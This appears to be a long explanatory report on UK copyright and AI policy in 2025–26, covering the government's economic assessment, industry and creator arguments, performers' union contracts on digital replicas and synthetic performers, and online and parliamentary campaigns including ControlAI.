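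The Copyright Licensing Agency and two partner organisations were developing a collective licence for training generative AI. The BPI, the record companies' trade body, argued that collective licensing would earn labels only a fraction of what they could get from direct deals. That may well be true for labels, but less so for people with small catalogues.

Most respondents wanted labels on material made entirely by AI, but they disagreed about human work edited with AI tools. The Association of Photographers feared that automatic labels would make a retouched photograph look machine-made. OpenAI said it knew of no reliable way to label text, because anyone can use another model to reword a passage. Reuters reported that Britain would consider requiring labels, but the taskforce's job was to propose best practice.

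Since 1988, British law has given 50 years of copyright to works that a computer generates without a human author. The copyright belongs to whoever made the arrangements needed to create the work, which for an AI image would usually be the person who typed the prompt. The government proposed to abolish this protection unless evidence of its value emerged, while keeping copyright for human work made with AI assistance. Of those who answered the question in the online survey, 78 per cent opposed keeping the protection. OpenAI said that removing it would not affect the company. The change might give some clients a reason to hire an illustrator, because a rival could freely copy a purely AI-generated picture. It would make less difference in music and film, where separate rights in recordings would still apply.

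People in Britain have no general right to control the use of their image or voice. Performers have rights over recordings of their performances, but an AI imitation may not contain any part of a recording. Someone as well known as Stephen Fry, whose voice an AI system imitated for a documentary without his permission, might be able to sue over a false endorsement. An unknown voice actor probably couldn't, because the claim depends on a commercial reputation. The government said it would consider a new digital replica or personality right. Some performers wanted a right they could never sign away, while organisations that represent them commercially often wanted a transferable one. If the right is transferable, a studio or label may ask for it in the performer's contract.

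### The economic assessment

The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the shorter of the two reports, contained no estimate of what any option would cost or earn.

Officials compared each proposed change with leaving the law alone. They didn't know how the licensing market would develop under existing law, so they considered two possibilities. In one, developers keep training abroad on material they find online and buy few licences. In the other, court rulings, foreign laws or better blocking software push them to buy many more. The officials then described how each option might affect copyright owners, AI developers and AI users.

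The effect of a broad British exception on creators depends partly on American law. If developers can already train freely in the United States, the exception would cost creators relatively little, because those developers weren't paying them anyway. But if American courts started requiring licences, the exception could lead companies to train in Britain to avoid paying.

Most of the assessment's monetary figures are for the size of industries. The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024, and the AI sector about £12 billion. The first figure includes £62 billion from software and computer services, a category that covers much of the AI sector. Without that category, the creative industries contributed £84 billion, about seven times as much as AI.

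Forecasts put the AI sector at between £20 billion and £90 billion by 2030, assuming growth of 10 to 40 per cent a year. Wider use of AI across the economy could add between £55 billion and £140 billion in 2030. Neither range measures the effect of changing copyright law. In an official survey, only about 1 per cent of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI.

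The assessment also cited a doubtful figure from the creators' side, that 99 per cent of surveyed creators said their work had been scraped without consent, and credited it to the Independent Society of Musicians. The figure comes from *Brave New World?* and most likely covers only photographers. The assessment also cited a survey by an artists' collecting society, in which 22 per cent of respondents had identified their work as used for AI training and 63 per cent were unsure.

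Officials acknowledged how much they did not know. Licence terms are mostly secret, and nobody could predict how many copyright owners would use an opt-out. There was little evidence on how copyright affects British companies that adapt foreign models. The government also said it was unclear whether AI would replace creative workers or make them more productive, and called the effect of copyright reform on that outcome "highly uncertain". It had commissioned research on the supply of and demand for creative works in AI training, and planned to collect more evidence from AI companies and the businesses that use their products.

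### The technology sector's case

Technology companies argued that strict copyright law only moves training abroad. The government did not know of any of the most advanced models being trained in British data centres. British companies produced about 11 per cent of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3 per cent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. OpenAI said American exceptions such as fair use had helped it invest there, and that a straightforward British regime would give companies similar confidence. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said developers would train on British works whatever the law was, and that Britain would miss "the economic upside".

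Creators and publishers replied that AI companies could buy licences, as some already did. The Publishers Association cited a report that developers spend only 0.1 per cent of their budgets on licences. The *Financial Times* told the government that AI developers and the creative industries need each other, and that existing copyright law lets both benefit.

The government's own evidence only partly supports the companies' argument. Britain's AI sector more than doubled its output in 2024 under the existing law. Among AI start-ups thinking of leaving, more people mentioned funding and access to a larger market than regulation. Energy and computing costs also affect where companies train. The argument about training abroad also weakens the case for an exception, because if a company can already train in the United States under fair use, a similar British rule gives it little reason to move.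 Smaller firms that can't easily train overseas would have more to gain from an exception.

The companies' second objection was the cost of disclosure. A single web page can contain works belonging to several owners, often with no record of who they are, and developers discard some of what they collect. The Startup Coalition said software could not identify every work accurately, so small companies would have to pay people to check. Others worried about revealing trade secrets.

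Many creators thought this was an excuse, because a company that buys or collects data should know what it has. Their case is strongest for lists of datasets and websites. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, said good documentation need not be burdensome and that its best-documented datasets were also the most downloaded. A complete list of individual works would be harder to produce, and the government thought it might not be feasible.

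Some respondents proposed, as a compromise, that developers publish their sources and answer requests about particular works. The Leeds illustrator could then ask about her 300 drawings without the company having to identify the owner of every picture on the internet. She would still depend on the company to search properly, including for copies that other people had posted.

Heavy disclosure rules also risked delaying products or driving them out of Britain. In a survey for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, 83 per cent of respondents expected transparency rules to cause delays. The association's members largely wanted an exception, so the figure should be treated with some caution. Meta had withheld an AI model from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, but the government said no such withdrawals had followed the EU's transparency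 requirements.

The technology sector's broadest argument was about people who use AI for purposes other than making art. The BioIndustry Association said life sciences companies struggled to get datasets and to understand the terms on which they could use them. It argued that once a company had lawful access to information, machines should have the same right as people to analyse it. Public bodies also worried about infringing copyright when they used AI tools.

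Creators' groups mostly answered that an exception for everyone would also cover the companies competing with them. UK Music said consent "must be obtained, never assumed", and predicted that its industry would lose millions in licensing revenue. But a model that searches medical papers does not compete with a songwriter, so researchers' needs support a narrow exception much better than the broad one the largest developers wanted. Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London suggested reforms along those lines that would support "the genuine advancement of human knowledge" rather than the production of "look-alike essays".

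### Did the campaign change the government's mind?

beSpacific's *Report and impact assessment on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quoted the BBC's headline that the government had backtracked "after outcry from major artists". The International Publishers Association's *Copyright update UK government statement on copyright and AI* mentioned both pushback from creators and negotiations with AI firms.

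AI companies had made the plan easier to drop. Several developers of large models told the government that too many copyright owners would opt out for the exception to be useful. OpenAI feared that it would have to check for new opt-outs before every training run. Piracy Monitor's *UK Parliament de-recommends copyright protection exception for AI, policy work ongoing* said OpenAI and Google had reportedly found the proposed exceptions too narrow. But Google's consultation response supported a modified version of the plan, and techUK, the technology trade body, said some members saw the plan (option 3) as the "minimum bar necessary".

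These objections explain why the opt-out had few defenders. Most of the developers who disliked it wanted a broader exception, and ministers would probably have moved towards option 2 if developers' complaints had decided the matter. Instead, ministers declined that option too, citing the creative industries' concerns and the uncertain position in other countries.

The weak evidence can't be the whole explanation either, since ministers had little evidence in December 2024 and still named a preferred option. By March 2026, more American lawsuits, new EU transparency rules and more licensing deals had given the government better reasons to wait. But the campaign had also made it politically harder to go ahead without good evidence. Campaigners, through the peers who held up the data bill in 2025, had forced ministers to publish an economic assessment, which did not clearly support the opt-out.

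Campaigning was therefore probably the main reason ministers retreated from an exception rather than widening it. Most of that influence came from the consultation and the parliamentary fight of 2025. The empty book appeared only eight days before the announcement, and the government said it would consider the Lords committee's findings in later work. The campaign's influence had limits, since ministers rejected the compulsory disclosure that creators wanted most.

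### How lawyers and creators' groups judged the result

DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026) called the outcome "a small step closer to clarity". The law firm pointed out that the government had neither changed the law nor said whether AI training was legal under it. *UK Copyright and AI Report* (2026), from the law firm Reed Smith, used its subtitle to declare the opt-out dead and ask what would come next.

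The technology industry did not treat the decision as final, as the title of techUK's *A reset not a retreat on AI copyright* shows. That gave creators reason to be wary. Stephanie Reeves of the British Copyright Council, which represents creators, publishers and other copyright owners, had said in *BCC welcomes recommendations of Lords Digital and Communications Committee report* that ministers "must decisively rule out any copyright exception". The government instead withdrew one proposal and kept narrower exceptions under consideration.

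Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, told the Lords on 26 March that the government had "not as yet found a solution that will address all the concerns", according to Hansard (2026). In May, the committee published the government's formal reply to its report, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Ministers again offered the taskforce and voluntary standards for labelling. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* found that the reply largely covered the same ground as the March report, with a little more detail on the next steps for digital replicas, labelling and creators' control of their work.

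## Spring and summer 2026: unions bargain over AI and jobs

Performers' unions were already negotiating over digital replicas with the companies that hire their members when the British government promised performers a consultation on the subject in March 2026. Unions usually negotiate collective agreements, which are contracts with employers that set terms for everyone they cover. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, completed one in June. Equity had an offer to put to its members by November, after more than two years of talks.

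### Why copyright does little for performers and employees

Most of the creators' campaigns demanded licences, which would pay whoever owns the copyright. In Britain, an employer normally owns what its staff write or draw as part of their jobs, so when a newspaper licenses its archive to an AI company, copyright law gives its reporters no right to refuse and no share of the money. The illustrator in Leeds works for herself, so she starts out owning her drawings.

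British actors are usually self-employed, but the production company normally ends up owning the film, and actors tend to sign over most of their rights in the recordings when they take the job. So even if the law required a licence for all AI training, AI developers would pay the production company first. Copyright also doesn't give anyone a right to be hired, which an actor needs if a producer can generate the character instead.

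A collective agreement can require producers to get an actor's consent before using a replica of them, pay a set rate for it, and prefer human performers. These terms apply to each performer's individual contract, so an unknown actor gets the same minimum protection as a star. Getting employers to agree is difficult, and usually depends on how much disruption the union can threaten.

### Equity's vote on digital scanning

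Equity negotiates screen actors' minimum terms with Pact, the trade body for most British film and television production companies. Streaming companies such as Netflix and Disney+ also use these terms. Equity and Pact last updated the agreement in 2021, and it still had no AI protections in June 2026, according to The Canary (2026).

Entertainment Partners' *Equity and Pact Start Negotiations for New UK Artist Agreements* (2024) reported that formal talks between the two had begun by August 2024. Ten months later, Pact had still made no counterproposal on AI. Tamsin Greig, Alan Davies and more than 1,400 other performers complained about this in an open letter, quoted in 4RFV's *Nearly 1.5k Actors Send Open Letter To Pact On AI* (2025). They said producers had scanned thousands of performers on set without their informed consent. They also called AI training a "red line" and promised to reject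 any deal that did not protect their personal data from being used for it.

In December 2025, Equity asked its film and television members if they were "prepared to refuse to be digitally scanned on set" to win adequate safeguards on AI, according to Wiggin. These scans capture an actor's face and body in enough detail for effects artists to build a computer model of them. IBC reported that 99.6 per cent of voters said yes, on a turnout of 75.1 per cent. IBC put the number of eligible voters at 7,732 and Screen Daily put it at 7,746, so about 5,800 people voted and about two dozen said no.

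The December ballot is better evidence of members' views than most of the surveys about lost work. Even if everyone who didn't vote was opposed, about three quarters of eligible members would still have been in favour. But the ballot was indicative, so members were only saying what they were prepared to do, and the result had no legal force. Equity would have needed a separate statutory ballot before it could organise a refusal, and an actor who refused a scan because of the December vote alone could have breached their contract.

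Two weeks before the result, Pact had described the negotiations to its members as mostly "constructive", according to *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI* (Rumney, 2025). After the vote, its spokesperson told Screen Daily that most productions don't scan their cast, and that those that do, such as films with many special effects, had been scanning long before generative AI, mostly to help with editing. The spokesperson added that producers tell actors when and why they are scanning them. That doesn't answer the open letter's complaint, because producers can tell actors about a scan without giving them a real chance to refuse.

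Pact had improved its AI offer by late January, apparently in response to the vote. Equity agreed to more talks but kept the threat of a statutory ballot (BroadwayWorld, 2026).

The threat was weaker than the result made it look, because producers can now build a replica from the footage they shoot for the film, without a scan. Refusing to be scanned would have disrupted expensive effects films but not stopped other producers from making replicas.

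### The 2026 Hollywood contracts

Hollywood writers were on strike for 148 days in 2023 before ratifying a contract that October, according to Reynolds (2023), in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*. Under that contract, studios could not credit AI as a writer or force writers to use it, and had to tell writers if any material given to them was AI-generated. The Writers Guild of America also reserved the right to challenge the use of its members' scripts to train AI. Its members approved the next contract on 24 April 2026. That contract lasts four years instead of the usual three, according to Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

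SAG-AFTRA bargains with the same employers, represented by the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). The two sides met from 9 February to 15 March, resumed talks on 27 April and reached a deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The union magazine's *Summer 2026* issue (2026) reported that voting ended on 4 June with 91.42 per cent in favour. Only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted, so roughly one eligible member in six voted for the deal. Dalton wrote that the deal was widely expected to pass and that a strike never seemed likely, which may explain the low turnout.

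The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030 and strengthens the AI rules that actors won in 2023. A summary for agents, Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), lists the main changes to the rules on digital replicas:

- The existing protections now clearly apply to replicas that producers make from ordinary footage, without a scan.
- Producers need a performer's consent before using a replica to dub her into another language, for films and programmes that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027.
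- During a strike, producers may not use a replica where they would need consent and the performer could refuse to work.
- If a performer supplies a replica of her own, the producer must pay at least the minimum day rate for using it, plus any residuals (payments for later showings) that a live performance would have earned.
- Producers must restrict access to replicas, and they usually remain responsible for how a replica is used after selling it.
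- Producers must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, although they don't automatically have to tell the performer what it is.

### One actor and her replica

Suppose an actor earns $1,300 a day for two days' work playing a nurse in a hospital film, and nobody scans her. During editing, the director decides that the nurse needs another scene. The effects team builds a replica of the actor from the existing footage instead of calling her back.

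Under the clause on replicas made without a scan, this is an "employment-based digital replica", the term that SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) uses for a replica made in connection with a performer's job. The producer therefore needs her consent and must give her a "reasonably specific" description of the new scene. SAG-AFTRA told members it expected an arbitrator to read "reasonably specific" as requiring a specific description.

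An exception covers digital changes that keep substantially to what the actor performed or to what was "scripted". Before 2026, a producer might have argued that "scripted" included the rewritten script. Now it includes only a script the actor received by the last day she performed the scene. The director wrote the nurse's extra scene after she had gone home, so the exception doesn't apply.

Under the 2023 contract, a producer who uses a performer's replica pays her daily rate, or the minimum if that is higher, for each day she would have needed to film the scenes in person, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. If the new scene would have taken three days, she gets $3,900, more than the $2,600 she earned on set. But the producer estimates the number of days. An estimate of one day would cut her payment to $1,300, and she may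 not know enough about the shooting schedule to challenge it.

How freely the actor can refuse depends on when the producer asks. Shaan Sharma, a union board member who voted against the 2023 deal, said that "consent at the time of employment isn't consent", because an actor who needs the job has to agree. Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) quoted his objection, which still applies after the 2026 changes. The actor in this example is in a fairly strong position, though, because she has already finished the job, and the producer could hardly have described the scene in her original contract before anyone had thought of it.

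The distributor may later want her replica to speak Spanish. If filming began in autumn 2026, the distributor doesn't need her consent for that, because the dubbing rule applies only to productions that start in July 2027 or later. Even for those productions, the rule protects the actor whose replica is used, not the Spanish voice actor who would otherwise have dubbed the part.

### Synthetic performers and AI training

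The producer could also have generated the nurse from scratch instead of hiring the actor. The contract calls such a character a "synthetic" if it looks like a real person but is not recognisable as a particular performer and has no human voice. Tilly Norwood is the best-known example.

Before the talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to propose that producers using a synthetic performer pay a union fund what a human would have earned in the role. This idea, nicknamed the "Tilly tax", would have removed much of the financial reason to replace actors. Two studio sources told TheWrap for its article *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that the idea was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

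Instead, the studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they did not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain over it. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed the fee a human actor would have earned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that union leaders said this would keep the use of AI actors minimal.

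The producer must also show that a synthetic adds value compared with a digital replica of a real actor. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said this makes it harder to use safety as an excuse. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the producer can use a replica of an actor, who would have to agree and be paid. He expected bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and the delay itself to deter producers.

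He may be right about a leading role in a film with a tight schedule, but a month's delay matters much less for a minor character the producer always planned to generate. The two sides also left "significant additional value" undefined, so arbitrators will have to decide whether saving money counts. The definition of a synthetic doesn't cover a computer-made face that speaks with a human actor's voice. A tax would have been simpler to apply because it wouldn't have required anyone to argue about artistic value.

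Film and television actors got even less on AI training. If a producer sells an outside company a licence to train a publicly available commercial AI system on the actors' performances, the producer must notify the union and, on request, discuss the deal, "including remuneration, if any". The actors cannot refuse. The rule does not cover a studio that trains its own model on its own films, or an AI company that copies a film from the internet without a licence.

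SAG-AFTRA had already won more from advertisers. According to the union, its 2025 commercials contract bans the use of performers' data to train AI without their consent and removes the economic advantage of synthetic performers. Actors have no such right to refuse AI training on their performances in feature films.

### What Pact offered Equity

The American deal gave Equity a benchmark for Pact's offer. In April the union had sent a delegation to Los Angeles, where it attended some of the negotiations and met producers who also use the Pact agreement. After SAG-AFTRA's vote, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", as Wiggin reported. Pact had defended its position in December by saying its terms were consistent with those in other countries, which helped Equity's case once the American terms improved.

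In June, Equity's members also approved a smaller deal that the union had negotiated with the Welsh producers' trade body, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*. It covers programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C and requires producers to get a performer's informed consent before they digitally recreate or reuse a performance.

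Equity announced Pact's offer in mid-November and recommended that its members accept. Creamer (2026) reports in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* that this was the first time all featured artists and stunt performers could vote on their terms. The ballot was due to close on 30 November. If members accepted, the terms would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

The replica terms closely resemble the American ones. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026) reported that producers would get permission only for a specific project, not "blanket consent". EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) relayed further details from The Guardian.

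| Subject | SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract | Pact's offer to Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to use a replica | Based on a reasonably specific description | Separate permission for each project |
| Payment for a replica | Daily rate for the days the actor would have worked | Payment when producers use it |
| Access to replicas | Only people with a business need | Only people with a business need |
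| Use during a strike | Banned where consent is required | Banned where consent is required |
| Synthetic performers | Must bring "significant additional value" | Safeguards to "prioritise human creativity" |
| AI training | Notice and discussion of some licences | No explicit protection |

The last row was Equity's red line in 2025. The union had asked for informed consent, but it told members that the offer included no explicit protection against AI training on their performances. Its general secretary, Paul Fleming, still called the terms "the best AI provisions in the business". That claim is hard to check because, as EconoTimes pointed out, Equity's public summary did not give the details. On training, at least, the offer is weaker than the American commercials contract.

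Fleming had a better case on his December demand for terms that would build on what American actors won in 2023. The ban on using replicas during strikes meets that demand, because SAG-AFTRA itself did not win one until 2026.

Members also had to vote on the package as a whole. Minimum fees would rise by about 24 per cent over three years for films with budgets above £50 million and by 9 per cent for television, and actors would receive some repeat payments after 10 years instead of 15. A performer who objected to the gap on training could vote against it only by also rejecting the pay rises and the protections for replicas. The old agreement had no AI terms, so Equity had a reasonable argument for accepting the terms it could get and negotiating over training later.

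### The employers' case for flexibility

Pact told Screen Daily that Equity was seeking "future-facing protections", and that these are difficult to agree when the technology's future is so uncertain. According to TheWrap, Hollywood studios have also always been reluctant to write rules for technology before they have an established use for it, and this reluctance contributed to the breakdown over AI in 2023.

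The employers are right that rules about technology go out of date. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 rules left enough doubt about replicas made without a scan that the union needed a new clause only three years later. But this is mainly a reason to write rules about what a producer makes, such as a replica of an actor, instead of how the producer makes it, and a much weaker reason to have no rule.

The studios' wish for flexibility also seems inconsistent with their request for a four-year contract, which they wanted for stability. If someone finds a gap in the replica rules in 2027, the union may have to wait until 2030 to close it. Synthetic performers are a partial exception, because the union and the studios will bargain over individual cases as they come up. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, thought those discussions would help the two sides write more concrete rules next time.

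Producers can also point to uses of replicas that benefit both sides of the negotiation. The British government has said that authorised replicas can lower producers' costs and earn money for performers. The actor in the hospital film might be glad to receive $3,900 for three days she didn't have to work. But the make-up artists, camera crew and extras who would have worked with her on those days wouldn't be paid for them, and SAG-AFTRA doesn't negotiate for most of them.

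### The Trades Union Congress's proposed law

Most British workers have no collective agreement. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most of the country's large unions, wants Parliament to give all workers some protection. In April 2024 it published a draft law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill.

The draft deals mainly with employers who use AI to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, discipline or dismiss. Before using such a system, an employer would have to assess its risks and consult workers or their union, and it would have to keep a register of the systems in use. Workers and job applicants could ask for an explanation of a decision and have a human reconsider it. The TUC also wanted stronger protection against unfair dismissal and discrimination by AI, and a ban on using emotion-recognition software to workers'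 detriment.

An actor could use these rights if a casting company's software rejected her audition tape. The rights would probably do less for a staff illustrator whose magazine starts using an image generator, because a human editor, not the generator, makes the decision to cut the illustrator's job. The TUC's draft, which Parliament has not passed, would therefore complement the creators' demands on copyright and the actors' agreements, but it could not replace either.

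### Bargaining compared with legislation

In March 2026, Crabtree-Ireland told a union conference in Washington that bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). His union's experience supports him on speed, since SAG-AFTRA and the studios negotiated for only about six weeks in 2026. CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) reported that the NO FAKES Act, which would let Americans sue over unauthorised replicas of their voice or likeness, had made progress in Congress but was still a bill in late June.

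Those six weeks followed a four-month strike in 2023, though, and the studios had good reason to avoid another. Bargaining was also slower in Britain. Equity (2023) asked the government for image rights in a March 2023 report, and three years later ministers had promised only to consult. The union's talks with Pact took more than two years to produce an offer, so members had no protection from either source for most of that time.

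The advantage in enforcement is clearer. An illustrator who suspects that a developer has copied her drawings must find evidence inside a company she has never dealt with, whereas an actor knows who hired her and what the producer agreed to. If an American studio breaks the rules on replicas, the union can take the case to arbitration for her. A British actor can rely on the terms in her own contract.

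An agreement binds only the companies that sign it or use its terms. Fleming said that 90 per cent of British film and television is made on Equity's agreements with Pact. But an agreement would not help an actor whose voice a stranger clones from an online clip, or stop a company abroad from making a series with synthetic performers and selling it to British viewers.

New kinds of production can also fall outside the standard terms. If Hollywood studios begin making micro-dramas (short serials filmed upright for phones) on more than an experimental basis, SAG-AFTRA can ask to discuss terms for them. If the talks fail, the union may publish recommendations for performers who negotiate alone. The clause does not apply to companies outside the studios' alliance, which own much of the micro-drama business.

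Freelancers outside film and television have the hardest time bargaining. The illustrator in Leeds may have thirty clients in a year, none of whom employs her, and no trade body negotiates for all of them. Competition law also limits how far self-employed people can set prices together. She could refuse a contract that lets a publisher use her drawings for AI training, but the publisher could offer the job to somebody else. Changes to the law are likely to matter more to her than any union agreement.

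Legislation creating a personality right would also help actors, because it would bind strangers and companies that have never dealt with a union. But if Parliament made that right transferable, actors would still need a collective agreement to limit how much of it they signed away.

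## June 2026: online campaigns, MPs and a meeting in the Commons

Freelance writers and artists rarely have a collective agreement to protect them, so they depend more on Parliament than actors do. On 7 June 2026 IBTimes UK reported that online anger about AI was turning into political pressure. The next evening, in the House of Commons, the MP John McDonnell gave members of the National Union of Journalists (NUJ) a very different account, according to London Freelance Branch: "We're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments."

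### The IBTimes UK article

IBTimes UK said a scattered backlash on TikTok, Instagram and X had grown into organised campaigns with "growing political reach". It gave three examples: Pull the Plug, which had helped organise the London march in February; Stealing Isn't Innovation, the American artists' campaign against unlicensed training; and ControlAI, a British non-profit that lobbies politicians about the most advanced AI systems.

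The evidence for Pull the Plug consisted mostly of popular videos. One clip, with more than 300,000 views, showed a humanoid robot firing a fake gun at a person during a role-play. A TikTok compilation about people using the chatbot Grok to make non-consensual deepfakes had more than 2.2 million likes. IBTimes UK linked both videos to the group but didn't report that the group had made either. Neither was about copyright or artists' jobs. IBTimes UK also said the group's "real presence" was on social media, although Transformer had reported on its street march.

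IBTimes UK reported around 800 signatories for Stealing Isn't Innovation and named some of the famous ones. This shows that many well-known artists agree with each other, but the article named no politician who had changed position because of the campaign.

The article also mentioned that TikTok labels some AI-generated videos and that China requires such labels. Both measures respond to the spread of AI-generated material and are unconnected to the three campaigns. A. Smith, an illustrator quoted in the article, thought concerns still needed to "move beyond social media reaction and towards legal protections".

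ControlAI is the only one of the three with parliamentary support. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties backed it, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. But their support was not for copyright reform, and social media had little to do with most of their signatures.

### What the parliamentarians signed

Politicians who support ControlAI put their names to four sentences in its *Campaign Statement*. They endorse warnings that AI could cause human extinction. They agree that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, but that superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, "would compromise national and global security". They also ask for binding regulation of "the most powerful AI systems".

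The statement does not mention copyright, licences, disclosure or pay. Parliament could meet all of the statement's demands without addressing the creators' complaints, since a model trained on pirated novels could still pass every safety test.

Some signatories cared about both subjects. Baroness Kidron, who wrote the disclosure amendments of 2025, signed the statement, and so did McDonnell. In February 2024, ten months before ControlAI began contacting politicians, McDonnell had sponsored a motion supporting the NUJ's campaign on AI and journalists' rights. The motion collected 25 signatures (UK Parliament, 2024). Creators could reasonably approach the people on ControlAI's list, but they would still have to persuade them about copyright.

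Their aims might also conflict. Baroness Berger, one of ControlAI's leading supporters, wanted official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, but also "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A larger British AI industry would need more training data, and some of its developers would probably ask for a copyright exception to get it.

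IBTimes UK overlooked much better evidence of parliamentary support for creators. In May 2025, 287 peers voted for one of Kidron's amendments, about six times as many as had signed ControlAI's statement a year later.

### How ControlAI won its supporters

The figure of more than 100 also dated from at least December 2025, when TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported it, citing The Guardian. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* put the total at 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so only about 7 per cent of MPs had signed.

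ControlAI started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. About three staff wrote to politicians to ask for meetings, where they explained the risk of extinction and invited the politicians to sign. They held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians they met who had not previously supported the cause signed afterwards.

People on ControlAI's British mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credited with between five and ten signatures, at most 8 per cent of the total. The estimate comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded. They were arguing for funding more briefings, so they may have undervalued the emails. But the emails would account for half of the signatures only if the true number were more than six times the upper estimate.

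On its website, ControlAI attributes its support from lawmakers "in part" to thousands of messages from the public. It has a reason to emphasise the messages because it wants visitors to write to their own MPs.

ControlAI paid for much of its online audience, which is ordinary advertising rather than an example of online anger growing into a campaign. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, the videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). One paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator got 1.6 million views. A sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million, although its best-known presenter, Hank Green, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*,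 counted 14 videos made with outside creators.

The signatures led to activity in Parliament. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence. On 18 March 2026, MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. McDonnell co-sponsored the amendment, which the Commons had not considered by early May.

Even so, in official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

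### Who watches videos about AI

The popularity of a few hostile videos is weak evidence of what most people see. *Memes > Doom*, a study by the American newsletter Free Systems, covered roughly 25,000 videos about AI posted on YouTube and TikTok in 2026, which together had more than 2 billion views. Software transcribed the videos, AI models sorted them by attitude and subject, and people checked some of the results.

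Free Systems found a ratio of about three to one between videos that embraced AI and videos that opposed it. The ratio most likely compares views, because Free Systems weighted its results by views, although the write-up sometimes refers to the number of videos. The robot clip's 300,000 views would be about 0.015 per cent of total views.

The last column of this table applies the three-to-one ratio to the study's figures for the main subjects on each side.

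| Subject | Attitude to AI | Share of that side's views | Approximate share of all views |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Memes and effects | Embraces | 43% | 32% |
| Careers and productivity | Embraces | 25% | 19% |
| Creative tools | Embraces | 15% | 11% |
| Creative theft | Opposes | 22% | 6% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Opposes | 19% | 5% |
| Job losses | Opposes | 13% | 3% |
| General dislike of AI | Opposes | 13% | 3% |
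| Existential risk | Opposes | 8% | 2% |
| Energy and data centres | Opposes | 6% | 2% |

The ratio doesn't measure public opinion. The largest category is content like AI-generated dancing pandas, which people can enjoy while still thinking developers should pay artists. One reader objected under the study that "views aren't endorsement", because platforms also show people videos they dislike. The study was also about American audiences. But it does suggest that anti-AI campaigners have a much smaller share of these platforms than they might think from their own feeds.

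The results for the hostile videos are more encouraging for artists, because creative theft was the biggest subject, with nearly three times the share of existential risk. On TikTok, the people posting about it used shared hashtags, encouraged each other to commission human artists and coordinated requests to take down AI-generated material. Yet ControlAI had won 125 signatures on existential risk, one of the least popular subjects. A large online following is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for getting politicians' support.

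### Shaming people who use AI

Many artists online criticise anyone who posts AI-generated pictures. In *Why shaming people about AI slop isn't enough to stop Big AI*, the technology blogger Dash (2026) accepted that this had worked among creative people and their fans, who often feel betrayed when they learn that something they liked was AI-generated. But he didn't think it could stop the largest companies, which have already allowed for being shamed in their business plans.

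Dash compared the tactic with earlier campaigns against technology companies. People became embarrassed about using Facebook but kept using it. The #DeleteUber campaign briefly frightened Uber's managers, who adapted and waited for the anger to pass. He thought that companies profit as much from embarrassed customers as from proud ones, and that shaming mostly makes people quieter about what they use.

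He is probably right about companies the size of OpenAI, but shaming may work better on those who commission art. A publisher that puts an AI-generated fox on the cover of a picture book has to sell the book to parents and librarians, and some of its own authors may complain. If a few of the Leeds illustrator's clients decide the saving isn't worth the embarrassment, she keeps those commissions. But shaming won't get her paid for the 300 drawings that developers may already have copied.

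At the NUJ's Commons meeting, Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, argued that "brand-shaming goes a long way" because companies change when criticism hurts them. She cited Google, which did not renew its Project Maven military contract after staff protested, though she thought the company had since softened its position. Google's staff also had more power over the company than outsiders criticising it online do, because it needed them to keep working.

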